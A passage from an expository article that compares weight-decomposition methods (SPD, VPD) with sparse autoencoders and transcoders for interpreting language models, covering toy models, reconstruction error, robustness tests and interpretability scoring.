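A small transformer can only do this in two steps. In the first layer, the 9 attends to the S before it and picks up the information that it follows an S. In the second layer, the final S attends to the token carrying that information and copies it. Christensen and Smith trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each, then decomposed the query, key and value matrices of both layers. (The queries and keys determine which tokens attend to which, and the values determine what information moves.)

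Christensen and Smith first had to change SPD, because in the original version a subcomponent's importance depends only on its own dot product with the current activation. In a sentence such as "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it may have to give both uses of "bank" the same importance, although only the second helps with "manager". They added a small attention layer to the importance network so that it could take the other tokens into account.

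SPD returned one subcomponent for each of five matrices and eleven for the second layer's value matrix, of which about five were active at once. Christensen and Smith think the value matrix needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were active mostly at the expected positions, and removing the supposedly unneeded ones left the prediction almost unchanged. However, it changed the first layer's attention pattern, which had a KL divergence of 0.385 from the original, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. One likely reason is that the training loss only measured the prediction at the final token, so attention elsewhere in the first layer could change without increasing the loss.

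They also ran SPD on GPT-2 small, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition needed 96 subcomponents, about 1 percent of the model's size. In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were active only on "obe" and "Bryant" and one only on "Woods". Suppressing those directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport but had little effect on other sentences. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer.

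The edit succeeded, but GPT-2 small's true mechanisms aren't known, so the decomposition can't be checked against them. Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores the facts, but they also cite earlier research showing that a fact can be edited at a place where the model doesn't store it. A decomposition that only has to work on two sentences can also use the leftover weights to build a new circuit. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time during training. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) point out that no earlier application of SPD had checked whether the output survives adversarially chosen ablations. The toy results above therefore rest on random masks, which can miss faults that a deliberate search would find.

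### When several mechanisms look like one

In the toy model of superposition, each feature has its own column, and the columns point in different directions. Weight decomposition is harder when several mechanisms write along the same direction.

Suppose a weight matrix contains 64 rank-one circuits. Each reads its own feature, but they share eight write directions, with eight circuits to each. Circuits that share a write direction can merge into one rank-one piece, like the French and code mechanisms described earlier, so the matrix is also the sum of eight merged circuits. If only one of the 64 features is present at a time, SPD's importance loss doesn't favour either the 64 circuits or the eight merged ones, and SPD could return eight subcomponents that each respond to eight unrelated features.

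Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the rest of the network. If later layers treat the eight features identically, a single piece that responds to any of them is a fair description of this matrix. But if other matrices handle each feature differently, the merged piece combines eight separate mechanisms under one label. VPD's frequency loss would penalise the merged solution more than the 64 pieces, but wouldn't rule it out.

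### A transcoder that memorises

Dictionaries can merge features too, usually ones that occur together. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes a case in an informal note from Anthropic. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then replaced a fraction of the training data with one fixed input, **p** = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network processes **p** like any other input, but the transcoder learned a latent that detects **p** and outputs **p**.

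A small example shows why this can happen. Take three inputs that are never negative, so that the correct output equals the input, and use four latents:

- Latent 1 reads x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ and writes to the first output. Latents 2 and 3 do the same for x₂ and x₃.
- Latent 4 reads x₁ + x₂ + x₃, has an offset of −2, and writes (1, 1, 1).

On (1, 0, 0), only latent 1 is active and the output is (1, 0, 0). On (1, 1, 1), only latent 4 is active, with strength 1, and the output is (1, 1, 1). Both outputs are correct and use one latent each, whereas the faithful solution needs three latents on (1, 1, 1). On (1, 1, 0), however, the four latents output (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If that input is rare in the training data, the error adds very little to the transcoder's training loss.

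According to Olah, this failure requires that the training data repeat an input and that the training reward sparsity. Sparsity matters because the extra latent replaces several others. The amount of memorisation depended on the product of the repetition and the sparsity reward, and the effect was only marginal when 5 percent of the data was repeated. Language models probably do memorise some passages, and a latent for a memorised passage is then correct. A researcher who finds such a latent in a real transcoder can't tell from the latent alone whether the model or the transcoder memorised the passage.

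Olah's proposed fix uses the *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01 at the point (1, 1, 1), only the first output of the original network changes. In the four-latent transcoder, the same change raises all three outputs through latent 4. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for the squared difference between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Computing both in full would take a lot of computation, so training instead nudges the input in a random direction and compares how the outputs of the network and the transcoder respond, which gives the same penalty on average.

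In the toy model, matching the Jacobian removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three affected inputs stayed slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder could still get around this constraint with latents that have large weights and very negative offsets. These latents change the Jacobian but are rarely active, so the sparsity penalty barely affects them. An exact match may also be undesirable in a real model, because features share neurons and the Jacobian includes small side effects of that sharing. Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

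A weight decomposition could make the same mistake and use a single part for **p**, but because its parts must add up to the original weights, it would then need more pieces on other inputs. For example, the input matrix can be split exactly into three pieces that read x₁, x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁. Only the first is nonzero on **p**, but (1, 0, 0) needs all three, where the ordinary split needs one. This split uses fewer pieces on average only if **p** occurs more often than inputs that contain x₁ but neither x₂ nor x₃. The transcoder, by contrast, can accept small errors on rare inputs. This is a calculation about three inputs, and a trained decomposition might behave differently.

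### A language model with known neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer transformer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight strongest stay on for each token. The layer's output is therefore always a sum of eight known vectors. SAEs and transcoders are designed to recover sums of this kind, so their results can be checked against the known vectors.

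These neurons are also fairly easy to understand. Korznikov and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to describe a neuron from the passages that activate it most, then use the description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activate the neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well and 50 percent for guessing.

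They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the five MLP layers and gave both the correct settings, with 8,192 latents and eight active per token. For each true neuron, they took the vector it adds to the residual stream, found the latent with the most similar vector, and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709. The SAE scored 0.465 with its decoder vectors and 0.410 with its encoder vectors. A set of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.23. The transcoder also predicted the layer's output better, with a normalised squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The ranking was the same with four or 16 active latents and with two other kinds of dictionary, each trained three times.

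Transcoders do better than SAEs here, which makes sense because an SAE only has access to the layer's output. But the transcoder's score is surprisingly low. Its formula is almost the same as the layer's, and it had the right number of latents, so it could have copied the layer almost exactly. It reproduced the output to within 1 percent, but its vectors were, on average, only about as close to the true ones as two directions 45 degrees apart. Dead neurons can't explain this, since only 3.5 percent of neurons never fire. Neurons that fire very rarely may explain more of it, because the average gives them the same weight as common ones. A small reconstruction error didn't mean that the transcoder had found the right parts, even in a layer designed to have them.

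### No shared test yet

No published experiment seems to have run a weight decomposition and a dictionary method on the same toy model and scored them the same way. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders, and the SPD paper compared SPD with APD. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) tests another weight-based method but doesn't compare it with a dictionary method either. The method looks for directions in weight space whose sparse combinations reproduce the gradients of the network's output, so it uses the effect of small changes to the weights, whereas SPD removes whole pieces. Chrisman and colleagues report near-perfect recovery of the known subnetworks in a series of toy models of increasing difficulty. They designed the toy models themselves, and two of the three also worked on SPD.

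SPD's score of 1.000 and the transcoder's 0.709 are not comparable, even though both are average best cosine similarities. SPD got its score on networks with at most 40 features, while the transcoder had to find 8,192 neurons in a language model.

The Sparse Transformer could be used to test both methods, but the test would be too easy for a weight decomposition. The correct vectors are already the columns of the layer's output matrix, so the method would only have to leave the columns separate. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP layer to imitate the sparse one, and each neuron in the dense copy mixes about 150 of the sparse neurons. That layer would be a much better test because neither method could get the correct vectors directly from the weights. However, a layer trained to imitate another layer's outputs may not compute them in the same way.

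## What does each method leave unexplained?

Real language models have no known answer to compare with, so researchers use a weaker check. They run the model on only the parts that a method marks as active and measure how far the result is from the original. A large difference means the method has missed something, but the parts can still be wrong when the difference is small. For example, the transcoder above matched a layer's output to within 1 percent using vectors about 45 degrees from the true ones.

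In weight decomposition, "reconstruction" can refer to the full set of parts or to the subset needed on a given token. VPD's subcomponents and the delta component Δ add up exactly to the original weights. But only about 205 subcomponents are needed on an average token, according to VPD, out of roughly 10,000 that ever matter, and a model running on those 205 only approximates the original.

Any matrix can be written as an exact sum of arbitrary subcomponents and a remainder Δ. For example, a matrix might have rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a randomly chosen subcomponent might read (0, 1) and write (5, 0). As a matrix, the subcomponent has rows (0, 5) and (0, 0). Adding a Δ with rows (2, −5) and (0, 2) gives the original matrix exactly, although the subcomponent has nothing to do with what that matrix does.

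Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each training text has its own component that produces the model's output on that text and is marked as important only there. One last component makes up the difference between all of these and the original weights, so the sum is exact. Each training text needs only one component, but the decomposition is just a lookup table and would fail on any new text. VPD excludes it by requiring the model to keep working when the unneeded components are left on or removed in any combination.

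### The error that dictionaries leave

An SAE rarely rebuilds an activation exactly. If the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE returns (3, 3), the *reconstruction error* is the vector (0, 1). Researchers summarise these errors with the *fraction of variance unexplained*, which is the sum of the errors' squared lengths over many tokens divided by the sum of the activations' squared distances from their mean. If the mean is zero, this token adds 1 to the numerator and 25 to the denominator, so the fraction for this token alone would be 4 percent.

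If a trace through SAE latents leaves out the error, later layers receive (3, 3) and may behave differently, so the trace no longer describes the original model. The usual solution is to add the error back, so that later layers receive (3, 3) + (0, 1) = (3, 4). The error then appears in the circuit as a separate *error node*. Circuits made of transcoder latents use the same method, where the error is the MLP layer's real output minus the transcoder's.

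On any input, the error is a known vector, so researchers can calculate how strongly it affects later parts of the circuit. But no latent describes what it represents or how earlier parts produced it, so the trace stops there. If half the evidence for an answer passes through error nodes, half the circuit is unexplained, even though the model's output is exactly right.

SAE reconstruction error can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs have about 16,000 latents for each of 26 layers, with close to 100 active per token. On the paper's task prompts, they left 6 percent of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53 percent at layer 22. The prompts may account for part of this, since an SAE can do worse on text unlike its training data.

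The unexplained variance is also a poor guide to how much the error affects the model's predictions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, they replaced the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the predictions. Squared error gives little weight to small parts of an activation, even though a small part can determine which word the model predicts next.

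The same experiments show that how much an SAE hurts predictions depends on where it is placed. Replacing attention outputs hurt predictions more than replacing MLP outputs or the residual stream. For the latter two, the SAEs recovered most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and gradually improved in later layers. Results for one layer are therefore weak evidence about a whole model.

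### Dark matter

Making the dictionary larger reduces the error but may never eliminate it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that the error falls towards a constant above zero as the dictionary grows.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder, which they call *dark matter*. They tested how much of the error one can predict by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix. Suppose an SAE has no latent for the third coordinate. The activation (1, 2, 0.5) leaves the error (0, 0, 0.5), and (4, 1, 2) leaves (0, 0, 2). A matrix that keeps only the third coordinate predicts both, so this is *linear error*. If the SAE instead has a latent that fires only when the third coordinate is above 1, the first error is still (0, 0, 0.5), but the second is zero. No fixed matrix can predict this error for all activations, so part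 of it is *nonlinear*.

Engels and colleagues ran SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted matrices to predict each SAE's error from the model's activations. They fitted the matrices on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. The matrices predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its squared length. Large SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

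The shortness of SAE reconstructions does not seem to fully explain why a matrix can predict their error. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the real activations, and a matrix could predict the missing length. But if that were all it predicted, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

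With the number of active latents held fixed, a larger dictionary reduced the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same in the middle layers of both Gemma models and fell somewhat in other layers. If the trend in the middle layers continues, the nonlinear error makes up much of the constant error that larger dictionaries can't remove. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error but made explanations longer.

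Engels and colleagues then checked whether the nonlinear part differs from the linear part by training a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the SAE trained on linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower when a language model tried to interpret them. These differences are modest and come from a single starting SAE. More importantly, adding either kind of error back improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

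Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They replaced the encoder's usual single-step choice of latents with a search for a better combination of the same number of latents. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so badly chosen latents, as in the example with the cut-off at 1, can't explain most of the nonlinear error. Predicting it from SAE outputs in earlier parts of the network worked slightly better, but each output explained only 4 to 14 percent of it.

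These figures describe SAEs from 2024. Later work supports the split between linear and nonlinear error but also shows that better SAEs leave less error overall. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text, both for Gemma-2-9b. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. This would be expected if a dictionary for a narrower domain can learn more of the missing linear features but still can't learn the nonlinear part.

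*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also reduces error, by changing the function that turns the encoder's readings into latent strengths. In all eight main comparisons, which covered GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, the new SAEs had lower error than existing SAEs that used almost the same number of latents per token. In a wider test on Pythia-160m, they had lower error than 47 of 51 existing SAEs, tied with three and did worse than one. So some of the error in older SAEs came from their design and not from the model's activations. However, the lower total doesn't show whether the nonlinear part of the error shrank.

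### The delta component

Δ is the closest thing VPD has to an error node. It is one fixed matrix for each weight matrix that VPD decomposes, whereas an SAE's error is a different vector on every token. Researchers have to run the original model to find the SAE's error.

Training pushes the model to work without Δ, but Δ isn't limited to rank one like the subcomponents, so it could still contain a lot of computation. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues remove Δ and measure the *cross-entropy loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Lower is better. The original four-layer model scores 2.71, and without Δ but with every subcomponent fully on, it scores 2.72. Δ therefore contributes very little to the predictions.

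VPD leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into next-token predictions. These matrices hold about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and they stay intact in every test.

### Running the model on fewer subcomponents

The loss rises when VPD also switches off the subcomponents it marks as unneeded. Every row of this table except the first leaves out Δ.

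| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

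A loss of 2.71 corresponds to an average probability of 6.7 percent (geometric mean) for the correct next token, and 2.94 corresponds to 5.3 percent. The sparse version is noticeably worse than the original but still predicts text reasonably well.

*Pretraining compute recovered* compares a loss with the original model's own training history. The original trained for 100,000 steps and reached the sparse version's loss of 2.94 at about step 11,800, so the sparse version recovers 11.8 percent. The percentage falls quickly as loss rises, because most of the improvement came early in training and the last 17.6 percent of steps lowered the loss by only 0.01. A score of 8 percent therefore doesn't mean that the decomposition has lost 92 percent of what the model learned. The percentage also depends on the training schedule, because the learning rate was still close to its maximum at step 11,800.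 A short run that lowered it on schedule would probably reach 2.94 sooner, which would make the percentage smaller.

Removing the unneeded subcomponents raises the loss to 2.94, which is 0.22 higher than at full strength, so they do have some effect. Scaling them at random, which leaves them at about half strength on average, gives a lower loss of 2.84. Each one may have a tiny effect, but there are nearly 10,000 of them. VPD's training allows the higher loss from removing them because it also rewards using fewer subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues say that importance is a matter of degree, and suggest that a future version could predict a range of cut-offs, giving explanations from short and rough to long and accurate.

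The activations inside the model change too, because VPD trains only on the final output. With random scaling, the mean squared error in these activations was 0.41, and adding a loss targeting this error reduced it only to 0.33. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a perfect match would be undesirable, since part of each activation is superposition noise that the model doesn't use. These errors aren't normalised, so they can't be compared with the unexplained variance of an SAE.

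Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure for compute recovered. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, and the model recovered 10 percent of the compute when it used the SAE's reconstruction of that layer. VPD recovers 8 to 27 percent while replacing 24 matrices at once, so Bushnaq and colleagues say it compares favourably.

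The two figures can't show which method leaves less unexplained, because they differ in ways that don't all favour the same method. The 27 percent comes from random scaling, which leaves thousands of unneeded subcomponents partly on, while an SAE's inactive latents contribute nothing. The fairer range for VPD is 8 to 12 percent. Each percentage also refers to a different model's training history, and GPT-4 is far larger than a four-layer model. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. But replacing one layer should do less damage than replacing parts of every layer.

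### Searching for the worst combination

Random scaling tests only typical combinations of unneeded subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues also ran their adversarial search on 128 texts of 512 tokens each and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that always gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,277). After 160 steps, the altered model has a much higher divergence, so it must be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. The search never removed a subcomponent that VPD marks as fully needed.

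Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness isn't the goal, because a search can exploit the noise from idle circuits. If 100 idle circuits each add either 0.1 or −0.1 to some quantity, their total is typically about 1 in size. A search that keeps only the 50 or so positive ones raises it to about 5.

This is a good argument against an unrestricted search, but it doesn't explain the results in the table. The search behind those results had to use the same scaling values for every text. Keeping a circuit on might add 0.1 on one text and −0.1 on another, so the search should have gained little from the noise, yet it still broke the model.

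Part of the argument could still hold in two ways. First, the search adjusts tens of thousands of values, so it may still have tuned them to these 128 texts. Testing the same values on new texts would settle this, because damage due to tuning would mostly disappear. Second, some idle circuits might add noise with the same sign on nearly every text. But they would then have a consistent effect on the model's computation, so calling them unneeded would be at least partly wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they think much more robustness is achievable.

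One suggestion is to judge a decomposition's robustness by how people will use it. This seems reasonable for small edits, since someone who removes a few subcomponents is unlikely to hit a combination that took 160 steps of deliberate search to find.

Tests with random scaling are less reassuring for Bushnaq and colleagues' larger aim of combining explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model. If one text needs subcomponents 1 and 2 and another needs 2 and 3, a model with all three active should work on both texts. Combining thousands of texts this way would switch on large groups of related subcomponents, which random scaling almost never does. They propose searching among these combinations in future work, but say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for this purpose.

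### What the exact sum guarantees

The subcomponents and Δ add up to the original weights, so with all of them on, the model is identical to the original on any text, including text unlike the training data. An SAE with its error added back is also exact on every input, but researchers have to compute that error from the original model for each new text, whereas Δ is the same for all texts.

The sum also means that the subcomponents VPD drops on a token can still be studied. Like the 205 needed subcomponents, each of the nearly 10,000 unneeded ones has a read vector, a write vector and a list of texts on which it matters. Someone who finds a sparse explanation too inaccurate can add subcomponents back and see which ones help, whereas an error node is a single unlabelled vector.

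Finally, editing a subcomponent changes the model's real weights by a known amount. If **u** changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2) while **v** stays at (1, 1), the subcomponent's matrix changes from rows (2, 2) and (0, 0) to rows (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the model's own matrix changes by the same difference. The sum doesn't guarantee that the edit will have only the intended effect, which depends on whether the subcomponent is unnecessary on other texts. The random example at the start of this section would also pass the sum test.

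## Which does better on the same small language model?

Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed VPD, compared it with transcoders on their four-layer language model. VPD beat transcoders trained in the usual way. When they instead trained the transcoders on the model's final predictions, as they had trained VPD, some did better than VPD. But those transcoders did well only when the test matched their training conditions.

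### The test

The model was trained on an uncopyrighted part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It needs an average of 205 subcomponents per token, with 92 in the last layer and 19 in the second.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter components with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which each cover one MLP layer, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They trained both kinds of transcoder with BatchTopK, using dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active.

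They then replaced all four MLP layers at once with each method's sparse version and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose. A rise of 0.1 would lower the average probability of the correct next token from 6.7 to 6.0 percent, and a rise of 1 would lower it to 2.4 percent.

VPD trained on 13.1 billion tokens (400,000 steps, with 64 texts of 512 tokens per step), 26 times as many as the transcoders' 500 million. Transcoders may need far less training because their task is simpler, but some of VPD's advantage could come from the longer run.

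### Counting the active parts

If two decompositions predict equally well, the one with fewer active parts gives the shorter explanation. That holds only if the parts are about equally complicated, and here they aren't.

With 768 numbers in a residual stream vector and 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer, and leaving out the single offset that a latent may have, the sizes are:

- A PLT latent has one vector for reading and one for writing, so 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers.
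- A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has one vector on the residual stream side and one on the neuron side, so 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.
- A CLT latent in the first layer reads once and writes to all four layers, so 768 + 4 × 768 = 3,840 numbers. In the last layer it writes only once and has 1,536.

A subcomponent also does only half of an MLP layer's job, because it belongs to either the input matrix or the output matrix.

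Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways. The first was the number of active parts per module, where a module is one transcoder layer or one weight matrix. The second was the number of active parts that help to reconstruct one MLP layer's output. This number combines the active parts from the two VPD matrices and includes CLT latents from earlier layers. The third was the number of active parameters, meaning the numbers in the vectors of all the active parts.

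The choice makes a large difference. Suppose each method has 8 active parts per module:

| Method | Parts per module | Parts per MLP output, on average | Active parameters in four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 8 | 8 | 49,152 |
| CLT | 8 | 20 | 86,016 |
| VPD | 8 | 16 | 245,760 |

The CLT average is 20 because the first layer's output receives 8 latents and the last layer's output receives 32. Eight is also realistic for VPD, since 205 subcomponents across 24 matrices is 8.5 per matrix, although that average includes the attention matrices. At this setting VPD uses five times as many active parameters as the PLT, which would need 40 active latents per layer to match it.

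None of the three counts includes the rule for when a part is active. For a subcomponent, that rule is inside the large causal importance network. If an explanation has to include why a part is needed on one token and not on another, all three counts understate the length of VPD's explanations.

### Against ordinary transcoders

VPD had a smaller rise in loss than transcoders trained to match each MLP layer's output, for the same number of active parts, under all three of the ways Bushnaq and colleagues counted them. Its lead when counting active parameters is the most impressive part of the result, because that count is the hardest for VPD, whose parts are large and which needs two matrices per layer.

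However, VPD's training rewards good final predictions, which are also what the test measures. The transcoders are trained on squared error, which rewards matching the large parts of a layer's output even where later layers ignore them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the transcoders.

The comparison also left out skip transcoders, whose extra matrix would have 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights per layer in this model, all active on every token. That equals the parameters of 384 PLT latents, so a skip transcoder would do badly on active parameters. It might do much better on the other two measures, which would ignore the matrix or count it as a single part.

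### Training the transcoders on the model's output

To make the comparison fairer, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new PLTs and CLTs, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents, on the same KL divergence that VPD uses. The transcoder that replaces the first MLP layer makes small errors, which enter the residual stream. During training, the next transcoder can read either the stream with those errors or the stream from the original model.

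They used three modes:

- In *error-propagating* mode, each transcoder reads the stream that the earlier transcoders have altered.
- In *clean-input* mode, each transcoder reads the stream from a run of the original model, although its output still goes into the altered one.
- In *single-layer* mode, one transcoder replaces one MLP layer and the rest of the model stays as it was.

Suppose a model's residual stream is a single number, and each of its two MLP layers adds half of the number it reads. Starting from 8, the first layer adds 4 to make 12, and the second adds 6 to make 18. If the first transcoder adds 3 instead of 4, what the second transcoder should learn depends on the mode.

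In error-propagating mode, the second layer's replacement receives 8 + 3 = 11 and must add 7 for the total to reach 18, so it learns to multiply by 7/11. In clean-input mode, it receives 12 but must still add 7, so it learns to multiply by 7/12. In single-layer mode, the real first layer is still in place, so the replacement receives 12, must add 6, and learns to multiply by 1/2.

Only the last of these transcoders does what the second layer does. The other two have learned to compensate for the first transcoder's error, each in a way that works in only one mode. The total is 18.6 if the 7/11 transcoder gets clean input and 17.4 if the 7/12 transcoder gets the altered stream.

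The same thing happened in the language model, but the damage was far worse. The table gives the rise in loss for the PLTs and VPD.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested in another mode |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| PLTs trained clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| PLTs trained single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted) |
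| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The figure of 0.18 comes from a PLT with 32 active latents. With 16 it was 0.23, still well below VPD's 0.42. VPD's advantage over the ordinary transcoders therefore disappears once the transcoders are trained on the model's output and tested in the mode they were trained in. When the same clean-input transcoders are tested in the wrong mode, the loss rises by 3.5, which means that the average probability of the correct next token falls from 6.7 percent to 0.2 percent. CLTs showed the same pattern. VPD has no training mode in this sense, and its loss rose by about the same amount in all three tests.

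### What the brittleness means

A transcoder that copied its MLP layer exactly would score the same in every mode, because it would have no errors to pass on. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from the gap that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, as in the 7/11 example. If that's right, a researcher who traced a computation through these latents would partly be studying the other transcoders' errors instead of the original model.

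I find this convincing for the two modes that replace all the layers at once during training, because the rises of 1.6 to 3.5 are too large for ordinary error to explain. The single-layer PLTs, by comparison, never trained alongside another transcoder, so they can't have learned to compensate. Replacing one layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and four times that is 0.52 to 0.76. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, so most of the extra loss could be four separate errors adding up.

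VPD's stability is harder to interpret because Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons for it. First, the subcomponents sum to the original weights and use the model's own nonlinearity, so a sparse version of the layer is a subset of the real computation. Second, VPD masks a random subset of the matrices at every training step, so it has already been trained under conditions that resemble all three modes. The second reason has little to do with weights. Each transcoder was trained in only one mode, and a transcoder that switched randomly between the modes during training might also become stable. Training one would be the obvious way to separate the two explanations.

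A decomposition can be stable across modes without being accurate. VPD was worse than the clean-input PLTs in clean-input mode, and in single-layer mode its loss rose about twice as much as the loss of PLTs trained for that mode. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is expected of a faithful method, since a method that is free to compensate will beat one that isn't. But a decomposition could also be equally wrong in all three modes. The adversarial search in the previous section broke VPD's version of the model completely, and none of the three modes includes such a search.

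VPD's own numbers are also odd. Keeping only the needed subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, but doing so in the MLP layers alone, which changes less of the model, apparently raised it by 0.32 to 0.42. The two tests may have used different text, or the damage in attention and MLP layers may partly cancel. Either way, I wouldn't put much weight on a difference of 0.1 between VPD and a transcoder, but the mismatched transcoders are worse by more than ten times that.

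### Can a judge tell what the parts respond to?

A decomposition with a low loss and few active parts isn't useful if nobody can understand the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues compared how understandable the parts are using intruder detection, the odd-one-out test with five passages, which doesn't require anyone to write down what a part means.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes the method for sparse autoencoders. The intruder must be a passage that activates a different latent. If the latent under test responds to Scottish place names, four passages might mention Glasgow, Skye, Perth and Dundee, and an intruder about baking would be easy to spot. The score is the judge's accuracy averaged over ten bands of activation strength, so a latent can't score well just because its strongest activations make sense.

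A subcomponent doesn't have a simple firing strength as a latent does, so Bushnaq and colleagues used its causal importance instead. They also picked intruders with a similar density of activations, presumably so the judge couldn't identify the intruder by how much of the passage was active.

VPD scored much worse when every subcomponent with an importance above 0 counted as active than when importances below 0.1 were ignored. With the 0.1 threshold, VPD scored about the same as the ordinary PLTs and CLTs, and higher than the PLTs and CLTs trained on the model's output.

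The threshold is defensible. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0.02, VPD allows the model to run with 2 percent of it, so it would be strange to call the passage a typical example of what the subcomponent does. Dropping these cases also raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. Still, Bushnaq and colleagues tried several thresholds on VPD and relied on one that greatly improved its score. BatchTopK gives transcoders a cut-off too, but nobody chose it for its effect on the judge's scores. A fairer test would remove each method's weakest activations until the loss had risen by the same small amount, and then compare the scores.

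How often a part is active may also matter. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same test on latents from a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. It counted a latent as interpretable if the judge was right at least half the time, and almost no latent that fired very often gave a clear result. An active VPD subcomponent is needed on 2.1 percent of tokens on average, while a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 with 16 active fires on about 0.4 percent. If frequent parts are harder for the judge in language models too, the test is somewhat biased against VPD, and part of the threshold's effect is to make the subcomponents look rarer. A molecule model is weak evidence about language models, though.

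Some parts also have a role that a passage's topic doesn't reveal. Two of VPD's attention subcomponents are active mostly on the tokens just after the first token of a text. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each subcomponent from up to 30 example passages, and its labels for these two didn't mention this pattern. A judge looking for an intruder could easily miss it too.

None of the transcoders beat VPD on both tests. The ordinary ones were about as easy to interpret but lost more of the model's performance. Those trained on the output kept more of the performance, in their own mode, but the judge rated them less coherent. Together, the two tests support VPD more strongly than either does alone, provided one accepts the 0.1 threshold.

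### Replications and objections

Nobody seems to have rerun this comparison since its publication in spring 2026. Cao and colleagues came closest to an outside test. They trained VPD themselves on single matrices from three larger pretrained models, using 2 billion tokens and an average of 32 active components. They were promoting their own method and used different models and transcoders, so their scores can't confirm or overturn the results on the four-layer model.

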